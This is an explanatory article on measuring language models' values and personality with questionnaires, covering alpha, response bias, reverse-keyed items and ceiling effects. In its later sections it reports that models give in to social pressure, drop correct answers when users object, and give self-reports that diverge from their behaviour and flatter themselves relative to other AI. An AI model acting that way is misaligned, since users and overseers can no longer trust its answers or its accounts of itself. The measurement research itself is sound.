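Here, an alpha of 0.80 means that the choice of wording reliably pushes the model towards or away from freedom. A reader who saw only this figure would probably think instead that the questionnaire had worked well.

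### Rows that are whole conversations

If the model answers all ten items in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence the later ones. Suppose it chooses "freedom" 70% of the time on the first item. Each later answer has a 50% chance of repeating the first answer and is otherwise an independent draw with the same 70% probability. The rate on every item is still 70%, but the average correlation between items is 0.30 and alpha is 0.81. If each item were asked in a separate conversation, alpha would be zero.

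The alpha of 0.81 correctly indicates that a user who asked all ten questions in one conversation would get fairly consistent answers. But the model's overall leaning varies widely between conversations, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. A model that leaned towards freedom to the same degree in every conversation would have a lower alpha. Carry-over can also push alpha below zero, and might do so in the models for which Armstrong found that one "Yes" made the next less likely.

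Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) studied correlations within a conversation on a larger scale in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* They used a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together in people, while opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. Six models rated all 57 items, three for each value, in a single context. Each model did this 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

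For each model and prompt, the researchers calculated how the 19 values correlated across the 300 runs. They mapped the correlations, placing strongly correlated values close together, and compared the result with a map based on 53,472 people. With the basic prompt, which contained only the questionnaire's instructions, the models' maps matched the human map poorly, with a misfit of 0.42 to 0.92 (0 would be a perfect match). The best prompt told the model to answer as a person who held one particular value, for example "obeying all rules and laws". With this "value anchor", the misfit was 0.10 to 0.23.

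Rozen and colleagues did not report alpha, but their correlations depend on the rows in the same way. Under the basic prompt, the runs differed only in sampling and in whether the questionnaire described men or women. At temperature 0, only the questionnaire version differed. A model with perfectly coherent values would give nearly the same 57 answers in every run, leaving almost no variation to correlate. A poor match to the human map is therefore weak evidence that the model's values are incoherent.

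The study concludes that language models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with coherent value priorities because, under the basic prompt, they either varied very little between runs or gave different answers to questions about the same value. Little variation isn't a sign of incoherence, since someone with settled values would also give the same answers each time. Different answers to questions about the same value are better evidence, and they can be found without calculating correlations across runs.

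The value-anchor results support a different conclusion, that the models have learned which values go together in people and can use this when playing a character. The prompt mentioned only one value, yet the models also gave high ratings to its neighbours on the circle and low ratings to values on the opposite side. But the differences between runs came from the assigned characters, so the correlations don't show how a model's values are organized when it isn't playing one.

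Because the models answered all the items together, carry-over may have strengthened these patterns. Two Llama models produced a similar fit with the value anchor when given the questions one after another instead of all at once. Ruling out carry-over would require asking each item in its own conversation, with the same anchor each time.

### Rows that are personas

When the rows are personas, the row variance is the spread between the characters that the researcher has assigned. Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no items as many different people. The personas' shared variance, meaning the variance of their overall leanings, is 0.05, and the remaining variance is 0.20 per item. Alpha is then

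$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.20/10} = 0.71$$

This alpha just passes 0.70, the usual threshold for an acceptable scale. If the researcher chose more similar personas and the shared variance fell to 0.01, alpha would fall to 0.33, even with the same model and questions.

This effect can be large. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2005 study of 270 working Americans' attitudes to retirement, using people simulated by the open model Qwen3 14B. The questionnaire had four scales of five or six items, rated from 1 to 7. Some personas consisted of three facts (age, gender and country). Others had seven, including income and education, and another group added an average of 465 answers that a real person had given in a national survey.

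| Scale | Alpha for people | Three facts | Seven facts | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the future | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Knowledge of retirement planning | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Tolerance of financial risk | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Retirement saving | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

(Another table in the study gives alphas for the simulated people that differ from these by up to 0.09.)

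On the first scale, alpha ranges from 0.20 to 0.71 for one model answering the same six questions. The personas built from three facts had little to distinguish them, and 88% of them gave one of their ten most common answer patterns on that scale. These alphas don't measure how coherent Qwen's own attitude to the future is.

The seven-fact personas came closest to the human alphas overall. Garzón and colleagues rightly did not take this as proof that they were realistic. They also reported the variance of the items and of the scale averages, which makes it possible to separate the shared variance from the rest:

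| Scale and personas | Average item variance | Shared | Remaining | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future, seven facts | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Future, survey answers | 1.21 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Risk, seven facts | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Risk, survey answers | 1.19 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

On the future scale, overall leaning varied about as much among the survey-based personas as among the other kind. The survey-based personas had a lower alpha because their answers varied more from item to item. This variation could be a virtue, since a person may save money for emergencies and still find the distant future too uncertain to plan for.

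Garzón and colleagues attribute the seven-fact personas' high alphas on both scales to items that vary together within a narrow range. That explanation fits the future scale but not the risk scale, where the seven-fact personas had the slightly higher item variance. Their higher alpha on the risk scale comes mainly from larger differences between personas in overall risk tolerance.

The researchers also did not have the original participants' individual answers, so they could not check whether the item variances of real people were closer to 0.65 or 1.21. Other results suggest that the seven-fact personas were too simple. In the 2005 study, the effect of risk tolerance on saving depended on a combination of financial knowledge and thinking about the future. The seven-fact personas did not reproduce this interaction. The survey-based personas did, at about half the original size, but they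 also reversed the direction of a related effect.

The alphas for the seven-fact personas therefore suggest that the four scales distinguish these simulated people from one another about as reliably as they distinguish real people, but they don't show that the simulated people resemble real ones.

### Rows that are models

Alpha can be useful when a study compares models, because it measures how reliably a set of items distinguishes them. Like Hung's coefficients for separate outcomes, alpha would be zero if all the models valued honesty equally, no matter how consistently each one favoured it.

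Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used models as rows in *Value Portrait*, a benchmark of 520 short replies to real questions, such as what to do about loneliness or a stepson who gives up on video games. They had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and fill in a standard values questionnaire. A reply became an item for a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or higher with people's scores on that value. The researchers then had 44 models rate the replies at temperature 0 and averaged the ratings over six prompts.

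Alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. Han and colleagues conclude that the items for each value "consistently measure the same underlying construct". The figures do support a claim about comparing models. Models that agreed more with some power items also tended to agree more with the others, so a new set of similar items would probably rank these 44 models in much the same way. The researchers had grouped the items using human answers, so the models' answers might not have followed this pattern.

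Each alpha describes the whole group of models, so it doesn't show that any one model is coherent. On the benchmark's adjusted scores, one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.41 for achievement to 0.79 for benevolence. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ten scores all lay between −0.03 and 0.07, so it had hardly any value profile. Both models belong to the group whose alpha for power was 0.96.

A high alpha is easier to reach with a varied group of models, and the 44 models included a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Alpha would also rise if some models generally gave higher ratings than others, even if their values did not differ.

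### Why a high alpha does not show a single value

Even when the rows suit the claim, a high alpha does not mean that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has five items about caring for others and five about personal freedom. Across rows, items about the same value correlate at 0.6 and items about different values at zero. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.27, which gives an alpha of 0.78. This is above the usual threshold, although the ten items measure two unrelated values.

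Adding items makes this easier, because alpha divides the remaining variance by the number of items. Han and colleagues found 549 strong correlations between items and their ten values, or about 55 per value. With 55 items, an average correlation of 0.04 between items gives an alpha of 0.70, and 0.13 gives 0.89.

Some of their items also count towards more than one value. One reply to a lonely user suggests contacting family, old friends or colleagues. People's ratings of it correlated 0.49 with achievement and 0.37 with power. Han and colleagues see such overlaps as a natural result of Schwartz's circle, where these two values are neighbours. That is reasonable, but the overlap means that a high alpha for power could partly reflect achievement.

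Alpha can also be high because the items have nearly the same meaning. In the retirement questionnaire, one item is about having "accumulated substantial savings for retirement" and another is about having saved a great deal compared with one's peers. We should expect answers to these to correlate. A set of questions that covers less of the subject can therefore have a higher alpha.

*McDonald's omega*, named after the psychometrician Roderick McDonald, starts from an explicit model of what the items have in common. It treats each item as a mixture of a common factor $F$ and something specific to that item, $X_i = \mu_i + \lambda_i F + e_i$. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the item's connection to the factor. If $F$ has a variance of 1 and the specific parts have variances $\theta_i$ and are unrelated, then

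$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \theta_i}$$

Omega lets some items reflect the factor more strongly than others. Under this model, alpha equals the reliability of the total score only if all the loadings are the same, and otherwise it is too low. For five standardized items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, omega is 0.74 and alpha is 0.70. The loadings are more informative than this small difference because they show that two items are only weakly related to the factor.

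Researchers still have to check that one factor fits the data. A version called *omega hierarchical* allows for smaller groups of related items and counts only the variance due to a general factor that affects every item. The example with caring and freedom has no general factor, so omega hierarchical would be zero while alpha is 0.78.

Both versions of omega still describe differences between whatever the rows are, such as personas or models. If the rows are independent runs, there is no common factor to find. Conventional factor analysis also needs many more rows than items, which rules it out for 44 models and about 55 items per value.

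### Testing coherence in one model

For one model, the simplest useful test keeps items as rows and uses wordings or contexts as columns. This arrangement gave 0.89 in the freedom study. It shows whether the model's profile is stable, but not whether it makes sense. A model could reliably favour freedom in questions about speech but safety in questions about travel, for no apparent reason.

To find out whether a value lies behind the answers, a researcher can group the items by value and compare two variances. Suppose a model rates three items for each of 19 values, as in the questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues used, but in separate conversations and with enough draws to make sampling noise negligible. If the variance between values is 0.60 and the variance between items for the same value is 0.30, the coefficient for the values is

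$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.30/3} = 0.86$$

If the two variances were swapped, the coefficient would be 0.60, and the label "benevolence" or "power" would be a much weaker predictor of how the model rates a new item. Han and colleagues could run this test on each of their 44 models with the ratings they already have.

We should expect some variation in ratings of items that express the same value. Almost everyone agrees that it is important to look after close family. Fewer people would give up a career to do it, though both can express benevolence. People's average ratings of the same items provide a baseline. If a model's ratings of the three benevolence items differ in the same way as people's, the differences probably reflect the items and not a lack of coherence.

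A more demanding test changes the situation and checks whether related answers move together. For example, a researcher could tell the model that a decision affects thousands of people instead of one, and ask the same items about safety and freedom in separate conversations. If concern for safety is a single tendency, the safety answers should shift together, including on items where choosing safety means answering "no". The rows are now situations within one model, so covariances between items are evidence about how that model's answers are organized. Value anchoring has a similar design, except that it tells the model which value to adopt.

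Checks on the consistency of choices, such as predicting held-out choices from a fitted utility scale, also work for a single model. Prediction is a particularly good test when the held-out items cover a different subject. If a model's answers about speech and travel predict its choices about medicine, that is better evidence of a general value than a high alpha on thirty similar questions.

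## Telling a shared value from a habit of answering

Alpha can be high simply because some models agree with almost anything and others with almost nothing. To separate a value from this response bias, researchers need items on which the value and the bias would produce different answers.

### Forward and reverse items

Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item, such as "People should be free to say offensive things", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item, such as "The government should ban offensive speech", indicates less. A model that values free speech should agree with the first statement and reject the second, but a model that tends to agree regardless of content will agree with both.

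Meyer and colleagues turn this into a measurement model. Respondent $i$'s rating of item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. With enough items for the noise to average out, a respondent's mean ratings of the two kinds of item are

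$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

The trait pushes the two means in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Their covariance across respondents is therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma^2_b - \sigma^2_\theta$$

The two means correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively if they differ mainly in bias. When trait and bias are unrelated and there is little noise, a correlation of $\rho$ implies that bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of their combined variance.

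The same equations give estimates for a single model:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \frac{F_i - R_i}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat b_i = \frac{F_i + R_i}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 4.2 on forward items about freedom and 3.4 on reverse items. Its trait estimate is 3.4 and its bias is 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward items would get 4.2 and report a strong preference for freedom. One who used only the reverse items, subtracting each rating from 6, would get 2.6 and report a slight preference against it.

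### The same respondents with two different alphas

Suppose a group of models answers a ten-item questionnaire, with a trait variance of 0.1, a bias variance of 0.9 and a noise variance of 1 per item. If all the items are forward-keyed, any two have a covariance of $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$, and alpha is $1/(1 + 1/10)$, or 0.91.

If we reverse half of the items and rescore them, two items with the same key still have a covariance of 1, but two items with opposite keys have a covariance of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. There are 20 pairs with the same key and 25 with opposite keys, so the covariances add up to $20 - 20 = 0$ and alpha is zero, even though the models and their traits are the same as before.

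The questionnaire with an alpha of zero is the better measure of the trait. The trait contributes 10 of the 20 units of variance in its total score, or 50%, compared with 10 of 110, or 9%, in the all-forward version. Reversing half of the items removes the bias from the total, but the bias still weakens the correlation between forward and reversed items, which lowers alpha. A researcher can avoid this problem by pairing each forward item with a reversed one, taking half the difference between the two ratings, and calculating alpha from the five resulting scores, which gives 0.50 in this example.

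### Personality and risk in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues applied the test to 46 open models and 10 proprietary ones. The models answered a 300-item personality inventory and 24 measures of risk preference at temperature 0, usually with a new conversation for each item. Some of the risk measures were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In these tasks, an item counts as reversed if the risky option has the other label, so that a model that always picks B doesn't look like a risk-taker. For comparison, the researchers used existing data from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

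| Result | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse means, five personality traits | 0.61 to 0.81 | −0.82 to −0.69 |
| Share of variance due to bias, same traits | 81% to 90% | 9% to 16% |
| Correlation between an instrument's share of reversed items and the consistency of its items, 29 instruments | −0.95 | −0.41 |

On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the alphas fell to about zero, and on one task to −0.52. Even without the five models that gave the same number throughout the personality inventory, the correlations between forward and reverse means are 0.55 to 0.74, which puts the share due to bias at 78% to 87%.

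The link between reversed items and consistency also held when the method changed. Meyer and colleagues presented items in shared and separate conversations, flipped the answer options, and used the models' probabilities instead of their generated text. Across ten combinations, the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Many reversed items contain a "not", which language models sometimes mishandle, but leaving out the reversed personality items with negations hardly changed the correlations between the two means.

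Some models are biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a single correction for agreeableness would make the estimates for some of them less accurate.

### How far the result reaches

Like alpha, the 81% to 90% describes differences within a group of models and would be high even if they all had the same clear personality. To judge a particular model, a researcher needs estimates of that model's own trait and bias.

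The group also contains many small models. Half of the open ones have at most about 7.5 billion parameters, and none has more than 70 billion. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant. The proprietary models averaged 0.23 on an index of average bias that ran from 0.15 to 0.99 across models, while the open models averaged 0.48. The proprietary models' forward and reverse means still correlated positively, though less strongly, and ten models are too few for a precise estimate. The average human respondent scored 0.09 on the index, but this is a hard standard to meet because averaging over many people cancels out individual habits of agreeing and disagreeing.

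Temperature 0 is another limitation, because it can turn a slight preference for one number into the same answer on every item. Meyer and colleagues think that sampling would not change such large effects much, and the results based on probabilities partly support this view. Estimating each model's trait and bias from repeated draws would still be better.

The most serious question is whether the reversed items are opposites for the models. A model may disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" because it doesn't believe it has feelings. The equations would count this as a bias towards disagreeing, although the model is responding to the items' content. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a will.

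There is some evidence for this explanation. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models at temperature 1. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end of it tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. If the dimension reflected only a habit of agreeing, an item's content should not predict how closely the item followed it. Human ratings of six properties of the items, including these two, explained 22% of the differences in how closely items followed the dimension, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

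Researchers studying values can avoid this problem by writing items about what should happen, or what the model would recommend, instead of what it feels. For example, a model can agree or disagree with "The government should ban offensive speech" without having an inner life.

### Evidence of individual differences

Models can also differ in ways that a general bias cannot explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, including morality, emotional arousal and association with gender. They took five draws per word at temperature 1 and separated the variance into components, as in a G-study. The model component captures a model's general tendency to give high ratings, and the model-by-word component captures disagreements between models about particular words.

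The model-by-word component accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from other models' unusual ratings.

Some of the model-by-word variance may still reflect habits of answering. If one model uses the whole scale from 1 to 9 and another stays between 4 and 6, the gap between their ratings will vary from word to word, even if they rank all the words identically. The analysis would count this as model-by-word variance. The analysis also does not separate a model's reaction to a word from its reaction to that word under a particular prompt.

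### What yes-no questions mix together

Reverse keying works for yes-no questions too. A researcher can ask "Do you approve?" and, in a separate conversation, "Do you oppose?" Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" means support, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" means support. Huang calculates

$$\text{stance} = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pull towards "yes"} = p_+ - p_-$$

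Both run from −1 to 1. Without this pairing, it is easy to get the direction of a bias wrong. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms and concluded that in English they favour "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing, but the published counts suggest otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 67% of the questions that began "Do you agree" and to 59% of the same questions with "Do you disagree". These percentages would add up to 100% if the answers were consistent. They add up to 126%, so the model answers "yes" too often, and by Huang's formula its pull towards "yes" is 0.26.

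Three of the other models have totals of 120% to 130%, and GPT-4o has 98%. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing how often each model answered "no" with how often it chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. But on a "disagree" question, "no" corresponds to the first option.

Because "Yes" came before "No" in the prompt, these counts still do not show whether the models were drawn to the word "yes" or to its position. Huang separated the two by asking every question in both orders. The average pull over the two orders is due to the word, and half the difference is due to position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the second option.

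A model that often answers "yes" may tend to affirm whatever the question proposes, rather than favour the word itself. To test this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and independently varied the question, the meaning of the labels and their order. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull towards "yes" of only −0.08 in the yes-no format, so it would have passed an ordinary check. With neutral labels, its pull towards affirming was 0.42. Perhaps a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancelled out in the original format.

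A small pull can also mean that the questions were too easy. A model with a strong preference will give the same answer in any format, so the bias appears only when the model is close to undecided. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull towards either word, good evidence that it is robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small total pull, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and Huang's fitted model suggests that Gemini has large word and position biases in opposite directions.

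Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias by 0.70. Luna's yes-no bias stayed about the same with more reasoning, but its hidden tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

Researchers can avoid answer labels by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having another model classify it. In Huang's study, both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of such responses. The stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with those from numerical ratings. Asking both the "approve" and "oppose" versions and averaging the results worked equally well.

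### Self-reports and behaviour

Even without response bias, a questionnaire measures only how a model describes itself, which can be a poor guide to how it behaves. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, about half of the original rating-scale items were reverse-keyed, each model answered every item 30 times, and the final scales had alphas of at least 0.93. Yet the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their answers to ordinary requests. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded.

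Noise in the human ratings limited how high the correlations could go, but even after a correction for noise, the correlations for four of the five traits were between −0.18 and 0.26. The fifth trait, verbosity, had a correlation of 0.40 before correction, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.70 based on 25 models.

One explanation is that the questionnaire items and the ordinary requests were about different things. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched them more closely by turning questionnaire statements into situations where a user asks for advice. They sampled each of 25 models 20 times per situation. The models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. The prompt required the models to commit to one course of action, so they might have been more cautious if free to hedge.

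More specific questions can help. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable personality scores only weakly predicted their behaviour, but broad traits are poor predictors of particular actions in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a standard personality inventory with questions about the exact behaviour they would test. They varied the temperature, seed and system prompt for each of 11 models and checked whether changes in its answers went along with changes in its behaviour.

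When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three tasks, about as high as in people. The personality inventory predicted almost nothing. In separate conversations, the results depended on the task:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
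| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

For social pressure, the questionnaire apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Assigning personas made the self-reports more stable across conversations, but did not generally make them better predictors of behaviour.

Even a self-report that predicts behaviour may contain no knowledge specific to the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' predictions about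 themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35.

In some of these evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there were few differences for their self-reports to reflect. In others, the models differed a great deal, but their self-reports still did not reflect the differences. The models did, however, predict less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. A researcher who finds that a model's self-report predicts its behaviour should therefore ask the model the same question about AI systems in general and check whether that answer predicts the model's behaviour just as well.

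## Recognizing pinned answers and ceiling effects

A *pinned response* is an answer that is the same, or almost the same, on every draw. Pinned responses often sit at an end of the scale, where scores crowd together and the scale cannot register any remaining differences. This is a *ceiling effect* at the top of the scale and a *floor effect* at the bottom. Both are common in language models and can make a reliability coefficient take almost any value.

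### Three answers out of 400

Suppose a model rates four statements about honesty from 1 to 7 in each of 100 runs, and a researcher calculates alpha with runs as rows. If the model answers 7 every time, all the variances are zero, so the formula contains 0/0 and alpha is undefined. The table shows what happens when a few of the 400 answers change from 7 to 6.

| Change | Sum of item variances | Variance of totals | Alpha |
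|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| One run answers 6 on one item | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| One run answers 6 on two items | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| One run answers 6 on all four items | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Four runs each answer 6 on a different item | 0.04 | 0.039 | −0.04 |

In the last two rows, every item has 99 sevens and one six, so a chart of the answers to each item would look the same for both. Alpha is 1 in the first case, where all the sixes fall in one run. Moving three of them to other runs, so that the sixes fall in four runs as in the second case, lowers alpha to 0.

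The same thing happens with real questionnaires. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained language models to imitate people's survey answers. When a model generated each answer separately, the share of teachers choosing each option was nearly right, but alpha was off by 0.77 on average. With a method that generated whole questionnaires and matched the same shares, alpha was off by only 0.003.

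A hundred identical runs are perfectly repeatable in the everyday sense. Alpha is undefined for them because it depends on differences between runs, so the undefined value here is not evidence against the model.

Other coefficients behave the same way. In one condition of the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, 99.7% of the scores for giving in to social pressure were at the floor, and the intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently a study can rank the models, was about zero.

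A low alpha also doesn't show that a model's answers are stable. Independent draws give an alpha of about zero whether the answers vary a little or a lot, so even a model that picked its ratings at random would have an alpha near zero. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports an alpha for each model, using the model's 30 runs as rows, and interprets values near or below zero as high determinism. The study also compares each model's average scores in odd- and even-numbered runs, which is a much better test of stability.

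One nearly constant model can also distort an average. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated alpha for 11 models on a personality inventory, with different temperatures, seeds and system prompts as rows. The mean for extraversion was 0.24, although the median was 0.70. They attribute the low mean to GPT-4o Mini, whose answers hardly varied and whose alphas they describe as about zero. Without that model, the mean is 0.63 in their table and 0.50 in their text. To lower the mean to 0.24, GPT-4o Mini's alpha must have been about −3.7 if the table is right, or −2.4 if the text is right, rather than about zero.

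Values like these are possible because alpha has no lower limit. It falls far below zero when changes on some items cancel changes on others, so that the totals vary less than the items do. Reverse-keyed items make this more likely, because a run that shifts every rating up by one point raises the scores on the forward items and lowers those on the rescored reverse items.

### How much room the scale leaves

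On a scale from $a$ to $b$, answers with a mean of $m$ cannot have a variance above

$$(b-m)(m-a)$$

On a scale from $a$ to $b$, the variance of answers with mean $\mu$ is at most $(b-\mu)(\mu-a)$. This is because $(b-X)(X-a)$ is never negative for an answer $X$ on the scale, and its average equals this limit minus the variance. On a scale from 1 to 7, the limit is 9 when the mean is 4, but only 0.59 when the mean is 6.9. The actual variance is usually much smaller, because it reaches the limit only if every answer is a 1 or a 7. If a mean of 6.9 comes from a mixture of 6s and 7s, the variance is 0.09.

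The limit also applies to differences between models. If a group of models has an average honesty score of 6.9, the standard deviation of their scores cannot be above 0.77, however much the models differ in what they would do.

Less spread usually means lower reliability. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. If the error variance stays the same while the observed variance changes from $S^2$ to $S^2_{\text{new}}$, the reliability changes from $r$ to

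$$r_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1-r)\,\frac{S^2}{S^2_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the error variance is 0.10. In a varied group of models with an observed variance of 1, the reliability is $1 - 0.10/1 = 0.90$. In a group of similar models with an observed variance of 0.25, it is $1 - 0.10/0.25 = 0.60$. Each model's score is equally precise in both groups, with a standard error of 0.32.

The formula assumes that the error variance stays the same, but it often falls near the end of a scale, because a model that nearly always answers 7 varies little from draw to draw. If the error variance in the second group also fell to a quarter of its original value, the reliability would stay at 0.90, so scores crowded near the end of a scale can produce either a low or a high coefficient.

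### A high alpha with little spread

Song and Hong (2026) found a clear case of the second kind in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* In a Korean survey, 6,245 adults rated, from 1 to 4, how well they could do 14 tasks without help, such as sending a file or scanning for malware. Half of the tasks were on a PC and half on a mobile device. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered the same items while playing 1,300 personas with matching demographics, with each item in a separate conversation.

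| | PC, people | PC, personas | Mobile, people | Mobile, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Respondents with the lowest answer on all seven items | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

The personas' total scores had 41% of the human variance on the PC items and 51% on the mobile items. Their item variances were lower by almost the same proportions (45% and 51% of the human values), so the ratio of item variance to total variance in alpha's formula was nearly the same as for humans. Halving every answer's distance from its item's average would leave alpha unchanged for the same reason.

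The real people showed a floor effect that the personas did not reproduce. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% gave the lowest answer to every PC item, but no persona did. A test developer with only the simulated answers would have merged the two lowest categories and written harder items. Merging those categories in the human data would have put about a quarter of respondents at the bottom of the PC scale.

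In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) sensibly count it against a simulated sample when its alpha is higher than the human sample's. Comparing alphas would not have caught the problem in Song and Hong's mobile data, where the two values differ by 0.001. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compare the samples' standard deviations, and that would have caught it.

### Dropping the constant items

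Researchers sometimes remove items that everyone answers in the same way, and some software does this automatically. Suppose a group of models answers ten items about honesty. All the models answer 7 on six of them, and the other four, about white lies, have an alpha of 0.80. The constant items add nothing to any variance, so they affect alpha only through the factor $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of items. Dropping them raises alpha from 0.67 to 0.80.

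Dropping the six constant items also changes what the questionnaire measures. If the models average 5 on the four remaining items, their honesty score falls from 6.2 to 5, and that score is now about white lies. Dropping the items can be reasonable in a study that compares models. In a description of one model, however, they may be the most important finding, and the researcher should report them separately.

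### The same judge with very different coefficients

Range restriction can make a coefficient seem to describe a model when it mostly describes the test material. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers to science questions by deciding whether each answer contained each of the ten points on its checklist. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points they contained.

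For yes-or-no items, alpha is also known as KR-20, after the formula's number in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson. With answers as rows and checklist points as columns, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore have got almost the same result, so 0.5223 is not a sign of a poor judge, though many people would take it as one.

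The close match is partly a coincidence. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and independent mistakes at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.47 on average. Its actual mistakes tended to cluster in the same answers, which brought the coefficient back up. The 95% interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −0.07 to 0.07, so the data do not rule out an effect of mistakes.

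In a simulation, Zhu then kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. When every answer had a 50% chance of containing each point, KR-20 was 0.01. When this chance varied from 10% to 90% between answers, KR-20 was 0.68. At realistic rates, the judge's mistakes affected KR-20 much less. With the most varied answers, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered it by 0.04.

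The comparison with error-free verdicts is a useful check wherever correct answers exist. A model's values have no answer key, but a researcher can simulate a model with a fixed leaning on every item and calculate the coefficient it would get on the same questionnaire. If the simulated model also gets 0.50, the real model's 0.50 is no reason to call it inconsistent. The result depends on the leanings the researcher assumes, so it is best to try several plausible sets.

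The coefficient also gives little information about what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Someone deciding whether to use Haiku as a judge needs these error rates far more than KR-20.

### Claude at the bottom of the scale

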